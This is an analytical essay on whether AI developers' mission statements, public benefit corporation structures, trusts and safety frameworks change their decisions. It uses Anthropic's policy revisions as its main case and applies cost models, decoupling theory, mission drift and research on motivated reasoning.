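# Whether stated missions and governance commitments constrain AI companies' decisions

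## The question and the commitments it concerns

Each company that develops advanced AI has a mission statement describing its purpose. Most have added governance commitments, which are rules, structures or promises that they say will limit their later decisions. For example, OpenAI began as a charity, and Anthropic gave a trust the power to elect most of its directors. The large developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will have in place at each level of AI capability. The research institute GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that used such frameworks as a foundation.

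It is harder to establish whether the documents change what the companies decide, as Anthropic's case shows. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and withdrew the unconditional form of that promise. Its stated reason, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if a careful developer stopped alone, it would leave the pace to the least careful ones and lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

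The company promised to stop under certain conditions, withdrew the promise before those conditions arose, and justified the withdrawal by the purpose the promise had served. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, holds that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, though he credits it with saying so in advance. Anthropic holds that the combined risk from all developers was what mattered. An outsider cannot tell from the texts alone whether the 2023 promise ever constrained the company's decisions, whether anyone inside expected to keep it, or whether people who had meant it came to find good reasons for dropping it.

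### What it means to constrain

A commitment constrains a company when the company decides differently from how it would have decided had it never made the commitment but faced the same rivals, customers and technology. The difference can be one of degree, such as a release that comes three weeks later or a lower chance of signing some contract. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from having to estimate what the company would have decided without the commitment, because observers see only the decision it made.

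A kept promise therefore proves little about whether the promise constrained the company. In February 2026 Anthropic publicly set a goal of finding weaknesses in its own safeguards, by January 1, 2027, at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal in early October. Anthropic calls such goals forcing functions because missing them publicly would be damaging or embarrassing, which pushes it to act. This goal may have worked that way, but Anthropic chose it, said at the outset that it had a technical path in mind, and graded the result itself. A company that publishes its existing plans as promises will keep most of them, even though D₁ equals D₀ every time.

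It is also hard to tell from a broken commitment whether it influenced the company. In its running record of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short in the first year, including a round of model evaluations finished three days after a three-month deadline. Read strictly, that is a breach, but the team was probably working to the deadline, and without it the tests might have come much later. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, which is a sensible reason for the change, though the change also made the deadline easier to meet.

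Asking what a company would have done "without the commitment" should mean imagining the same people without the written safety policy, because the policy is what the company asks outsiders to rely on. People who worry about dangerous AI are more likely than others to write a safety policy and to hold back a dangerous model. They might hold the model back even without the policy, in which case their convictions explain the decision and the policy adds nothing. If the people are imagined away too, the comparison is between two different companies.

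A commitment can also have effects without constraining the company that made it. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop their own frameworks. That would be an effect even if the policy had never changed any of Anthropic's own decisions.

### Five kinds of commitment

Commitments differ in who can rewrite them and who, if anyone, can sue over them. The loosest kind is the mission statement, because management can reword it at will and nobody can sue over the statement itself. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed in October 2026, Anthropic called its aim of developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity its "Company Purpose". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the term in 318 pages and quoted the disclaimer, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company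 Purpose".

A stated mission gains legal weight when the company builds it into its legal form. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that benefit on its cover as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". To change it, the company must amend the certificate, which in Delaware generally requires board approval and a stockholder vote.

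Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth of them, can sue over how directors balance public interests against profit, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. Two million dollars is a small stake in a company worth around $1.3 trillion, the figure in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* at the end of November 2026. The larger obstacle to a suit is the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess decisions that directors make with care and without a conflict of interest. Customers, neighbours and humanity at large have no claim, and directors of an ordinary corporation already have much the same protection if they choose to consider such people. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the public benefit corporation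 form makes it lawful to balance public interests against profit but does not make directors accountable to the public.

Some companies have therefore put a controlling body over the directors or the business. OpenAI's was the board of its founding nonprofit, which sat above the for-profit subsidiaries and owed its duties to the charity's purpose. A board like this can reorganise what it controls, as OpenAI's did when it turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in 2025. *Amoral Drift* explains that usually only directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce a nonprofit's duties, and that Delaware law does not give donors that right. Anthropic's equivalent, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, operates under an agreement that is not public (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), so outsiders cannot check who could dissolve it.

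Safety frameworks are even easier to change. Anthropic writes its own and issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last six months of that period. It logs the changes publicly, gives employees channels for reporting breaches, and since April 2026 has let the trust approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. None of this gives outsiders the power to enforce the framework. In a second post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic can change the contents at any time and concludes that "the central principle is trust". Anthropic addresses duties imposed by statutes such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

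The last kind of commitment is a pledge to a government. Several AI companies gave the White House voluntary pledges in 2023. In September 2026, some of them were among the signatories when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. Scripps News describes the accord as a commitment to self-police, and NDTV Profit reported in *Robust Internal Control* (September 2026) that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A signatory can therefore withdraw, though doing so would have political consequences.

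### Three hypotheses

The constraint hypothesis is that a commitment sometimes changes a company's decisions, as the company claims. The show hypothesis is that the company keeps the commitment for outsiders to see while its daily work follows other rules, a practice organisational researchers call decoupling.

The belief hypothesis is that the commitment mainly affects what people inside the company believe. They argue for it to recruits, reporters, regulators and one another, and may come to believe it by doing so (self-persuasion). They may also weigh evidence in favour of the conclusion they want (motivated reasoning). Along the way, they can revise their idea of what the commitment meant. An employee who in 2023 thought a promise to pause meant that the company would pause could, by 2026, sincerely believe it had meant that the company would do whatever lowers total risk.

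The belief and constraint hypotheses overlap. If repeating a mission makes an engineer care about it, and she then blocks a launch, the commitment has constrained the company through her beliefs. The two hypotheses differ when beliefs follow the company's interests and the engineer comes to believe that the mission requires the launch.

Decisions that require a company to sacrifice money or position should distinguish the three hypotheses. If a commitment constrains the company, it should sometimes make such sacrifices when the text requires them, including when no outsider is watching. If the commitment is for show, the sacrifices should be small, visible and quickly recouped. Under the belief hypothesis, they can be large and sincere, but none should threaten the company's place among its rivals.

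It is hard to measure what a company gives up by keeping a commitment. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% the same day. The rise may have had nothing to do with the delay, but it makes it harder to count the decision as a sacrifice. It is also unclear which commitment could have caused the delay. Amodei's reason was a wish "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", which is different from a rule requiring the company to wait. After reading the prospectus filed a month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*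 that Anthropic would not slow development on its own.

Revisions are more ambiguous than critics tend to allow. Loosening a rule is some evidence that the rule had constrained the company, because a company has little need to rewrite a rule that never gets in its way, though the more natural inference is that the rule was never going to hold. A company that ignores a rule may also rewrite it, to avoid being caught openly breaking it. And people who have reasoned their way to a new view will want the text to match. All three hypotheses are therefore compatible with a company softening a commitment shortly before it would become a burden, which is roughly the timing Anthropic gave for its own change in 2026.

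The rest of the pattern is more informative. If the commitment constrains the company, the company should accept the disadvantages of the old wording until it changes, and some revisions should tighten the rule even when that hurts the company. If the commitment is for show, changing the text should not change practice, since the text never guided it. On the belief hypothesis, the people who make each revision will see it as a clarification, and the clarifications will consistently favour the company.

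Private records, such as emails, notes and sworn testimony, test the show hypothesis more severely than the other two. If it is right, insiders should discuss the commitment among themselves as publicity and give one another reasons that they do not give the public. If the constraint hypothesis is right, the records should include cases where someone wanted to do something and a colleague answered that the policy forbids it. The belief hypothesis and, for the most part, the constraint hypothesis imply that private reasons match public ones. Proof that insiders were sincere would therefore count heavily against the show hypothesis without ruling out either of the others. Distinguishing between those two requires records over time, to see whether people's interpretation of the commitment changed and whether it changed before or after the company's interests did.

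Public statements are the least useful evidence, because the company will say it acted for the mission under any of the three hypotheses. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic told investors its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at some cost to them. A company would disclose this if it meant it, but also if its lawyers wanted protection against lawsuits.

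### The main commitments in late 2026

The evidence mostly concerns five developers. All five are parties to the September 2026 accord (Google DeepMind through Google) and have published safety frameworks that they can rewrite on their own. They differ in legal form and in who chooses their directors.

| Company | Legal form and purpose | Who chooses the directors | Safety framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
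| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, since October 2025; to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | The nonprofit | Preparedness Framework |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation; to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the founders hold 50.1% of the votes for the rest | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
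| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation | Alphabet's stockholders; its two founders hold most of the votes | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Stockholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Frontier AI Framework, first published in 2025 |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a for-profit corporation that listed in June 2026 | SpaceX's stockholders; Elon Musk holds most of the votes | Risk Management Framework, first published in 2025 |

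## When a stated commitment binds: theory

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when making it does not directly affect the speaker's payoff, whatever the speaker does later. Cheap talk is still useful between parties who want the same outcome. For example, two AI developers that both want a common test for dangerous capabilities can agree on one by talking. When interests conflict, listeners have little reason to believe cheap talk, because a company would publish the same commitment whether or not it intended to keep it.

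A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that prevents someone from breaking their word or penalizes them for doing so. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. A company could hand a large deposit to a third party and agree to forfeit it if it released a model without certain tests. The developers' safety frameworks involve no such deposit, but publishing them gives employees, customers, journalists and regulators a text to cite if the company breaks its commitments. How far the text binds the company depends on how severely these people can penalize it.

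### The price of keeping, breaking and revising

Suppose a company has promised a safeguard and must now provide it. If it keeps the promise, it loses C. If it breaks the promise secretly, it risks losing L. The chance that someone finds out is q, so the expected loss is qL. The company can also revise the promise openly before breaching it, and lose R through criticism, resignations and lost trust. A company that minimizes its expected loss keeps the promise only if C is lower than both qL and R.

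Suppose a company has a 30% chance of being caught if it secretly breaks a promise and would lose $1 billion if caught, so its expected loss, qL, is $300 million. Suppose also that publicly dropping the promise would cost it $100 million, which is R. The company will build a promised safeguard that costs $60 million, but it will not carry out a promised training pause that costs $900 million. It will publicly drop that promise rather than cheat, because $100 million is less than the expected loss from cheating.

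Neither heavier penalties for breach nor better detection would change the outcome here. If a legislature quadrupled L, qL would rise to $1.2 billion, but the company would still revise the promise for $100 million. To hold the company to more expensive promises, someone has to make revision more expensive, for example by requiring the consent of an outsider who gains nothing from the company's growth. The company would then have to offer that outsider concessions, and the outsider might still refuse. In the table, whose figures are all invented, a consent requirement raises R to $1 billion.

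| Arrangement | qL | R | $60m safeguard | $200m safeguard | $900m pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | $300m | $100m | Kept | Revised away | Revised away |
| Penalty quadrupled | $1.2bn | $100m | Kept | Revised away | Revised away |
| Outsider must consent | $300m | $1bn | Kept | Kept | Broken secretly |
| Both | $1.2bn | $1bn | Kept | Kept | Kept |

A consent requirement on its own preserves the $200 million safeguard but gives the company a reason to cheat on the pause, so penalties and detection start to matter. The outsider must also be independent, because R hardly rises if the company can replace an outsider who refuses consent.

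C is net of whatever the company gains from the safeguard itself. A promise constrains the company only when C is above zero and below both qL and R. If C is negative, the company would provide the safeguard even without a promise. A long record of keeping promises with a low C is therefore poor evidence that a company will keep one with a high C.

Many safeguards also cost money every year, while a company pays for a revision once. At $60 million a year, the safeguard in the example has cost more than the revision by the end of the second year. A company that meant to keep such a promise, and did so at first, could still have a growing reason to rewrite it.

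R, the penalty for departing from a promise, depends on the promise's wording and on the company's rivals. An escape clause brings R close to zero once its condition is met, because the company can then depart from the promise without changing the text. Vague wording has a similar effect, since managers can decide that the promise does not cover the case at hand. R probably also falls when rivals loosen their own promises, because critics then have no better-behaved company to point to.

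The model represents a company as a single calculating person. But real companies include people who dislike breaking their word whatever the consequences, and their reluctance makes commitments harder to break or revise. Another assumption is that the company knows when it is breaking a promise.

### Decoupling

Sociologists of organisations have described how a policy can have no effect on the work without anyone deciding to cheat. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why modern organisations keep adding rules, offices and programmes when research had found that organisations often violate their own rules and fail to implement their own decisions. They argued that an organisation gains legitimacy and resources by having the departments and policies that public opinion, the professions and the courts regard as proper, whether or not these improve its work.

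Because the rules are general, they often fit particular cases badly, and some only add expense. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, a bus company must run its required routes even when it has few passengers. An organisation could refuse the rules, admit that they do not suit its work, or promise to reform, but each of these would damage its legitimacy. Even a promise of reform concedes that the present arrangements are not valid. Organisations therefore tend to keep the rules and loosen their connection to the work. They delegate to professionals whom managers do not watch closely, state their goals vaguely and avoid collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan wrote that hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.

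Nobody in such an organisation needs to be lying, because people assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs and overlook signs to the contrary. Meyer and Rowan considered this confidence "in no way fraudulent", because people committed to the formal structure also work behind the scenes to get the job done. Their argument weakens one test of the show hypothesis, which was that insiders would describe the commitment to each other as publicity. Employees can write sincere emails about a safety policy that has never affected a training run, because each may believe that some other team is applying it. How a company treats inspection may be a better test. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupled organisations to minimise inspection and keep the rest ceremonial, since a real inspection would expose the gap.

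Meyer and Rowan offered a theory with illustrations, and later fieldwork suggests that decoupling has more than one cause. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When a firm left its response to uncoordinated local units, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. An outsider who finds such a gap at an AI company therefore cannot infer that someone intended it.

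A company can also carry out its policy faithfully without achieving the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012) argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that researchers had concentrated on gaps between policy and practice and neglected gaps between means and ends, which they considered more common and more consequential. Outside pressure for transparency and accountability increasingly makes organisations do what their policies say, even where nobody can tell whether the policies work. An AI developer could run every evaluation in its safety framework on time and publish the results, yet miss the abilities that make its model dangerous. It would incur C in full and pass any audit of its promises without reducing the danger.

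Wijen (2014) argued in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that this failure is most common where practices, causes and results are hard to understand and chart. He was writing about voluntary sustainability standards, but the description also fits AI safety, where researchers disagree about what a passed test proves. Bromley and Powell expected organisations in this position to develop ever more complex internal structures, constantly reform themselves and often divert resources from their core goals. Anthropic's nine versions of its policy in under three years might be an example of constant reform. The number of versions is weak evidence, though, because a company that was honestly learning which safeguards work would also rewrite its policy often.

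### Mission drift

A company can comply with each policy in force and still, over several years, move away from the purpose the policies were meant to serve. Researchers on social enterprises, which pursue a social mission by selling goods or services, call this mission drift. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) identifies two difficulties in governing these organisations. They have to account for both social and financial performance, and they answer to several groups that may want different things. Financial goals have an advantage in both respects, because revenue is easier to measure than benefit to humanity, and because investors can withhold funds while the intended beneficiaries usually have nothing to withhold.

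Ebrahim and colleagues distinguished two types of hybrid. A differentiated hybrid, as Wolf and Mair (2019) explain, pursues profit and its mission through separate activities, like a charity that runs a shop to pay for a shelter. An integrated hybrid pursues both through a single activity, like a lender whose small loans to poor borrowers are both its business and its social purpose.

AI companies that treat building advanced models as part of their mission are closer to the integrated type. Anthropic's 2026 argument against pausing unilaterally makes continuing to compete part of its mission. If a charity runs a shop and a shelter, its accounts show drift when money moves from the shelter to the shop. An integrated hybrid has no separate mission budget that would shrink, and its managers can describe almost any commercial step as a step towards the mission.

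*Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* (Cornforth, 2014) traces drift to dependence on a single provider of resources and to competing commercial and social goals. An AI developer that relies on a few investors and suppliers for its computing power is exposed to both pressures. *Beyond shareholder value maximization* (Battilana et al., 2022) cites research that found conflicts between money and mission to be "the rule rather than the exception" in companies with two purposes. It adds that organisations trying to survive and become efficient can lose sight of their social goals.

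Drift can also take a company further than any single decision would, because R in the cost model is the cost of one visible change. If critics react mainly to large breaks, a company that would pay $100 million to drop a promise at once might pay only $2 million for each of ten small amendments with the same combined result. No single amendment would look like the company abandoning its purpose. (These figures are also invented.)

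The proposed remedies depend on people as much as on rules. Cornforth described organisations that separate commercial and social work, and others that integrate them through careful recruitment, socialisation and compromise. Ebrahim and colleagues gave the main role to the board, which has to set priorities between commercial and social aims. A board that compares each amendment only with the previous version will miss most of the drift, so it would need to compare each one with the original commitment.

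### Insincere promises that bind later

Several scholars have argued that a promise can bind even a speaker who did not mean it. *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (Elster, 2000) examines the Philadelphia convention of 1787 and the French assembly that first met in 1789. Speakers who want something for their own group often have to argue for it publicly in terms of the common good, and Elster called the effect "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". A small party that demands proportional elections in the name of democracy will find it awkward to oppose democracy when it works against the party's interests on the next question. The speaker must also choose a principle that does not match the group's interest too neatly, or listeners will recognize the self-interest behind it.

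This only works if some of the audience care about the common good, since otherwise nobody would gain by appealing to it. The audience must also remember what the speaker said before. A company that gives one reason to regulators and another to investors avoids the pressure to be consistent unless someone compares the two.

The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig used a related idea to explain why the European Union admitted countries from central and eastern Europe. *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement*, from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, recounts that Western leaders had preferred to offer these countries only trade through association agreements. But the member states had long declared that their community was open to European democracies. Applicants and their allies among the members quoted these declarations back to the reluctant governments, a tactic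 Schimmelfennig called rhetorical action. The governments could not refuse without exposing their own inconsistency, and he called this position rhetorical entrapment. They stopped objecting, mostly without changing their minds about where their interests lay.

Entrapment works only if the speaker has already endorsed the standard, the standard is clear enough to reveal a contradiction, and the speaker cares about its reputation with whoever points the contradiction out. Even then, the speaker can reinterpret the standard, deny that it applies to the case, or appeal to a competing value. AI companies can easily find competing values. Anthropic appealed to the purpose of its promise to argue against the promise's terms, and a critic who quotes the old text has to answer that argument before the shaming can work.

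The audience can change as well. In *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024) re-examined the theory after Russia invaded Ukraine and found strong support for it. They also warned that researchers need to specify its limits more carefully, because issues have become more politicised and populist forces that don't share liberal norms are competing for influence. An AI company would be hard to shame over a safety promise if its investors and its government had come to see caution as a weakness. Employees may be a more dependable audience, because people who joined a company for its mission can leave if it abandons that mission.

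Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen apply a more hopeful version of the argument to companies' statements on social responsibility. In such statements, which they call aspirational talk, managers describe the organisation they would like to have, and the description can prompt people to work towards it. For example, a safety team whose chief executive has publicly promised better security can cite the promise when it asks for engineers. This requires some people inside the company to take the words literally and have enough standing to insist on them.

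According to these theories, L and R in the cost model grow after the promise, as more people come to rely on it. A company may publish a commitment because withdrawing it looks easy, then find three years later that withdrawal has become hard. Meyer and Rowan give a reason to doubt that this happens often, since the audience may prefer not to look closely. A later section covers self-regulation in other industries, which offers some evidence of how often each outcome occurs.

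Shaming companies severely for hypocrisy may produce fewer commitments as well as firmer ones. Jeffers and Schaefer observe in *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* that people condemn a mismatch between words and actions whether or not they would object to either alone, and that good actions do not offset bad words or the reverse. A company that promises ten safeguards and provides six is therefore easier to accuse of hypocrisy than one that promises and provides none. The safest response for a company that fears the accusation is to promise less.

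### Promises that require the wrong act

James Madison later defended the secrecy of the Philadelphia convention by arguing that delegates who had taken public positions would have felt obliged to maintain them for the sake of consistency. Pressure to be consistent stops hypocrites from backing out of their commitments, but it also stops honest people from correcting mistakes. A company that writes a safety promise knows little about the models, rivals and threats it will face when it has to keep that promise. It may promise to defend against one kind of attack and later find that another matters more, or promise to stop training in circumstances where stopping would let a careless competitor take the lead. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has defended the flexibility of that company's policy partly for reasons like these.

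The case against rigid promises depends on how often they would lead to the wrong act compared with flexible ones. Let p be the chance that keeping the promise turns out to be wrong, and m the chance that a company with discretion drops the promise when it ought to keep it. Assume the two mistakes do equal harm, and that a company with discretion never keeps a promise it ought to drop. A rigid promise then leads to the wrong act with probability p, and a flexible one with probability (1 − p)m. If m is one half, again an invented figure, the rigid promise is better when p is below one third.

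Those who favour flexibility usually argue that p is high, which is plausible in a field that changes every few months. Their critics reply that m is high too, because the people who decide whether circumstances have changed would profit from deciding that they have. These people may come to favour the convenient answer without noticing, through processes the next section describes. An outsider with the final say would have less at stake but usually know less about the models.

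A company can lower p without keeping all the discretion for itself by writing foreseeable exceptions into the promise and naming someone else to judge whether they apply. For example, a promise to pause might lapse if an independent body certified that a rival without comparable safeguards had overtaken the company. Constitutions deal with the same problem by making amendments possible but slow. Some require a referendum or the votes of two successive parliaments, so support for a change has to outlast the crisis that prompted it.

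If the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, a company that had to give six months' notice before loosening a promise could fall behind its competitors while it waited. The notice period would make the promise hard to escape when keeping it was most inconvenient. It would also bind the company to the promise for six months even if everyone concerned already recognised it as a mistake.

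## How organisations come to believe their own justifications: theory

Under the belief hypothesis, people who drop a safety promise for a bad reason may sincerely believe the reason they give. Psychologists and economists have proposed several explanations of how they could come to believe it. Some explanations concern how a person's beliefs change, and others concern who works at the company.

### How individuals persuade themselves

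Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished two goals people can have when they consider a question. With an accuracy goal, they want the right answer. With a directional goal, they want a particular answer and search their memory for facts and rules that support it. They do not notice that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different answer, so they keep what Kunda called an "illusion of objectivity".

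Suppose a manager at an AI company wants to release a model on schedule and has to decide whether a worrying test result matters. She correctly remembers that a similar result last year came from a bug, that the testers used unrealistic prompts, and that a rival released a model with the same score. If she had wanted a delay, she might have remembered the two occasions when an early warning proved correct.

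Kunda also argued that people can believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They need a justification that they think would persuade a neutral observer, and when they cannot construct one they accept the unwelcome answer. The manager can justify a wide range of conclusions because researchers disagree about what a passed or failed safety test proves. She could justify fewer if a rule written before the test said that any score above 20 blocks the release. Vague wording therefore makes a promise easier to escape and also helps people believe that they are keeping it.

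People reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgment to others, but in the research Kunda reviewed, this happened only if they knew they would have to do so before they saw the evidence. If so, a safety board that asks a team for its reasons after the team has reached a view will mostly hear a defence of that view.

According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people find it unpleasant when their beliefs clash with what they have done, and because they cannot undo the act, they adjust the beliefs. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes a classic demonstration by Jack Brehm in which people chose between two things they liked about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, and afterwards liked the chosen one more and the other less. How far such findings generalise is disputed, including in Stafford's reply to Cushman, *Evidence for the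 rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*.

Later research narrowed the theory. Kunda reports that dissonance seems to arise only when people freely choose to do something whose bad consequences they could foresee, because that threatens their view of themselves as decent and intelligent. Many employees of AI companies meet both conditions, since they could work elsewhere and have read the warnings about the technology, sometimes in their own chief executive's essays. An engineer who turned down three other job offers has more need to believe that the work is right than one who had no other offer and can tell herself she had no choice.

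People may also deceive themselves because it makes them more persuasive. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) summarises William von Hippel and Robert Trivers's 2011 argument that self-deception first evolved to help people deceive others and then affected other behaviour. People who believe their own false story don't have to keep track of the truth as well, and they are less likely than liars to give themselves away.

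An AI company has to persuade recruits, investors and regulators that it is a responsible developer. If von Hippel and Trivers are right, the employees who do most of the persuading should hold the most favourable beliefs about the company, and should have come to think more favourably of it since they took the job. A survey taken at one time could not establish this, because a company would also tend to choose its most convinced employees as spokespeople.

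### How denial spreads through a group

The economist Roland Bénabou asked when one person's refusal to face bad news makes colleagues more likely to refuse as well. In his model, the members of a group work on a joint project. Each chooses whether to put in effort (e = 1) or not (e = 0), and effort costs c. Member i later receives

θ[αeᵢ + (1 − α)e₋ᵢ]

where e₋ᵢ is the average effort of the others and θ is the value of the project. The share α measures how much of a member's result depends on her own effort, so 1 − α measures how far her fate is in her colleagues' hands. The project's value is θ_H, which is positive, with probability q, and otherwise a lower figure, θ_L. Everyone sees the same news about which it is.

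A member who receives bad news can accept it and stop working, or deny it and carry on as if the news had been good. Denial is tempting because people enjoy looking forward to a good outcome and dread a bad one. The parameter s measures how much these feelings matter to them. The downside of denial is that the member puts effort into a project they should have abandoned.

Whether denial spreads depends on the sign of θ_L. If it is positive, colleagues who carry on regardless are still doing her some good, which makes the bad news easier to accept. If θ_L is negative, their persistence makes her future worse, the truth becomes more painful, and she has more reason to look away. Bénabou named this the Mutually Assured Delusion principle. He showed that when

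(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

there is a range of values of s for which the same group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial. The right-hand side is the loss that colleagues' mistaken effort inflicts on each member. It has to exceed the gap between the good and bad outcomes multiplied by the chance of the bad one.

Suppose a project is worth 10 if things go well and −10 if they go badly, with a 90% chance that they go well. Suppose also that α is 0.2, the effort cost is 1 and s is 0.25, ignoring discounting and any direct cost of denial. The left-hand side is then 2 and the right-hand side is 8, so the condition holds. The table gives one member's payoff after bad news has arrived.

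| | She accepts the news | She denies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colleagues accept the news | 0 | −0.5 |
| Colleagues deny it | −10 | −9 |

If her colleagues accept the news, they stop, and she does better to accept it and stop too, which gives her 0. If she denied it, she would lose 1 in effort and 2 on the project and gain only 2.5 from hope, for a total of −0.5.

If her colleagues carry on, she will lose 8 because of them whatever she does. If she accepts the bad news, she also loses 2 in dread, for a total of −10. If she joins them in denial, she loses 10 on the project and 1 on effort but gains 2 in hope, for a total of −9. (The hope is worth 2 instead of 2.5 because a person who habitually ignores bad news can be only 90% sure that her good news is real.) She is now better off denying the bad news, and so is everyone else for the same reason. They each end up with −9 when they could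 each have had 0.

Averaged over good and bad news, denial lowers each member's payoff by 1.35 in this example. Members would therefore gain by agreeing in advance to protect dissenters, which is how Bénabou explains whistle-blower protections and devil's advocates. But once members have put in their effort, a dissenter can only spoil their hopes, so they refuse to listen. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra. It gives AI companies a reason to adopt governance commitments early and make them hard to revise, even if everyone in the company is honest, because the people who will later have to hear the bad news may by then prefer not to.

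Bénabou also found that when a leader's mistakes hurt subordinates far more than theirs hurt the leader, subordinates tend to adopt the leader's realism or denial. He expected collective delusion to be most likely in groups working on new and complex technologies that are usually profitable but carry a small chance of disaster, and in groups whose members have few ways out. Advanced AI fits this description closely. An employee can sell her shares and resign, but she would not escape a catastrophe that affected everyone, so 1 − α stays high even after she leaves. The same logic could apply between companies. An engineer who is certain that rivals will press on whatever her own company does is in the bottom row of the table.

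The model's mathematics is better developed than the evidence for it. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a firm or market, and he relied on case studies of organisations such as NASA and Enron, which investigators examined because they had failed. Some of his evidence does show that insiders were sincere. Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved that money elsewhere, although they could have at nearly any point. Cheng and colleagues found that managers in the mortgage securities business were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the 2000s bubble than property lawyers or analysts of other industries were. People who risk their own money on a belief probably hold it. But the managers may not have talked themselves into theirs, since people who were already optimistic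 about housing may have gone to work in mortgages.

### Selection without persuasion

Selection can give a company convenient beliefs even if everyone in it is sincere and nobody has reasoned badly or changed their mind. Suppose people's estimates of the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe are spread evenly from 0 to 20%, with an average of 10%, and only people whose estimate is below 5% are willing to join a company that builds it. Staff estimates are then spread evenly from 0 to 5% and average 2.5%, a quarter of the overall average.

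An employee of this company should be only slightly reassured that her 500 colleagues all put the risk below 5%. They are capable and know the technology, but anyone who put the risk higher doesn't work there. She would learn more from the people who turned down the company's offers.

Selection can also look like a change of heart. Imagine that 100 people found a company because they are worried about AI, with estimates that average 15%. It then hires 900 people whose estimates average 2.5%. The company-wide average falls to 3.75%, and an outsider who reads ten years of internal documents might conclude that the company had gradually talked itself out of its fears. To tell the two apart, one would have to follow individuals over time. (A company with a reputation for worry could attract worried people, in which case selection would push the average up.)

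Companies gain from such sorting even if nobody plans it. Bénabou cites work by Van den Steen in which managers with a strong vision tend to attract employees who already share it, and the shared outlook reduces incentive and coordination problems.

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (Kovařík, 2025) makes selection part of a wider argument. A company that cared only about its finances would be indifferent between going bankrupt and destroying the world, since it loses everything either way. Kovařík imagines such a company choosing between a 10% chance of destroying the world, with no benefit otherwise, and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. The expected loss of market share is 10% under the first option and 20% under the second, so on financial grounds the company should choose the first. Kovařík lists mechanisms that could lead the company to do so even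 if virtually every employee preferred the second. These mechanisms differ in what employees would privately believe.

| Mechanism | How it works | Employees' likely private view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiduciary duty | Managers are supposed to serve shareholders, or use the duty as an excuse not to object | Could be anything |
| Selective hiring | The company recruits people who think the risk is low, who are shy of speaking up, or who comply for other reasons | Low estimates, or silent worry |
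| Firing dissenters | Each employee expects a more compliant person to replace her, so objecting seems pointless | Worried |
| Compartmentalised information | Recognising the risk requires several facts, and separate teams hold them | Unworried, because nobody has the whole picture |
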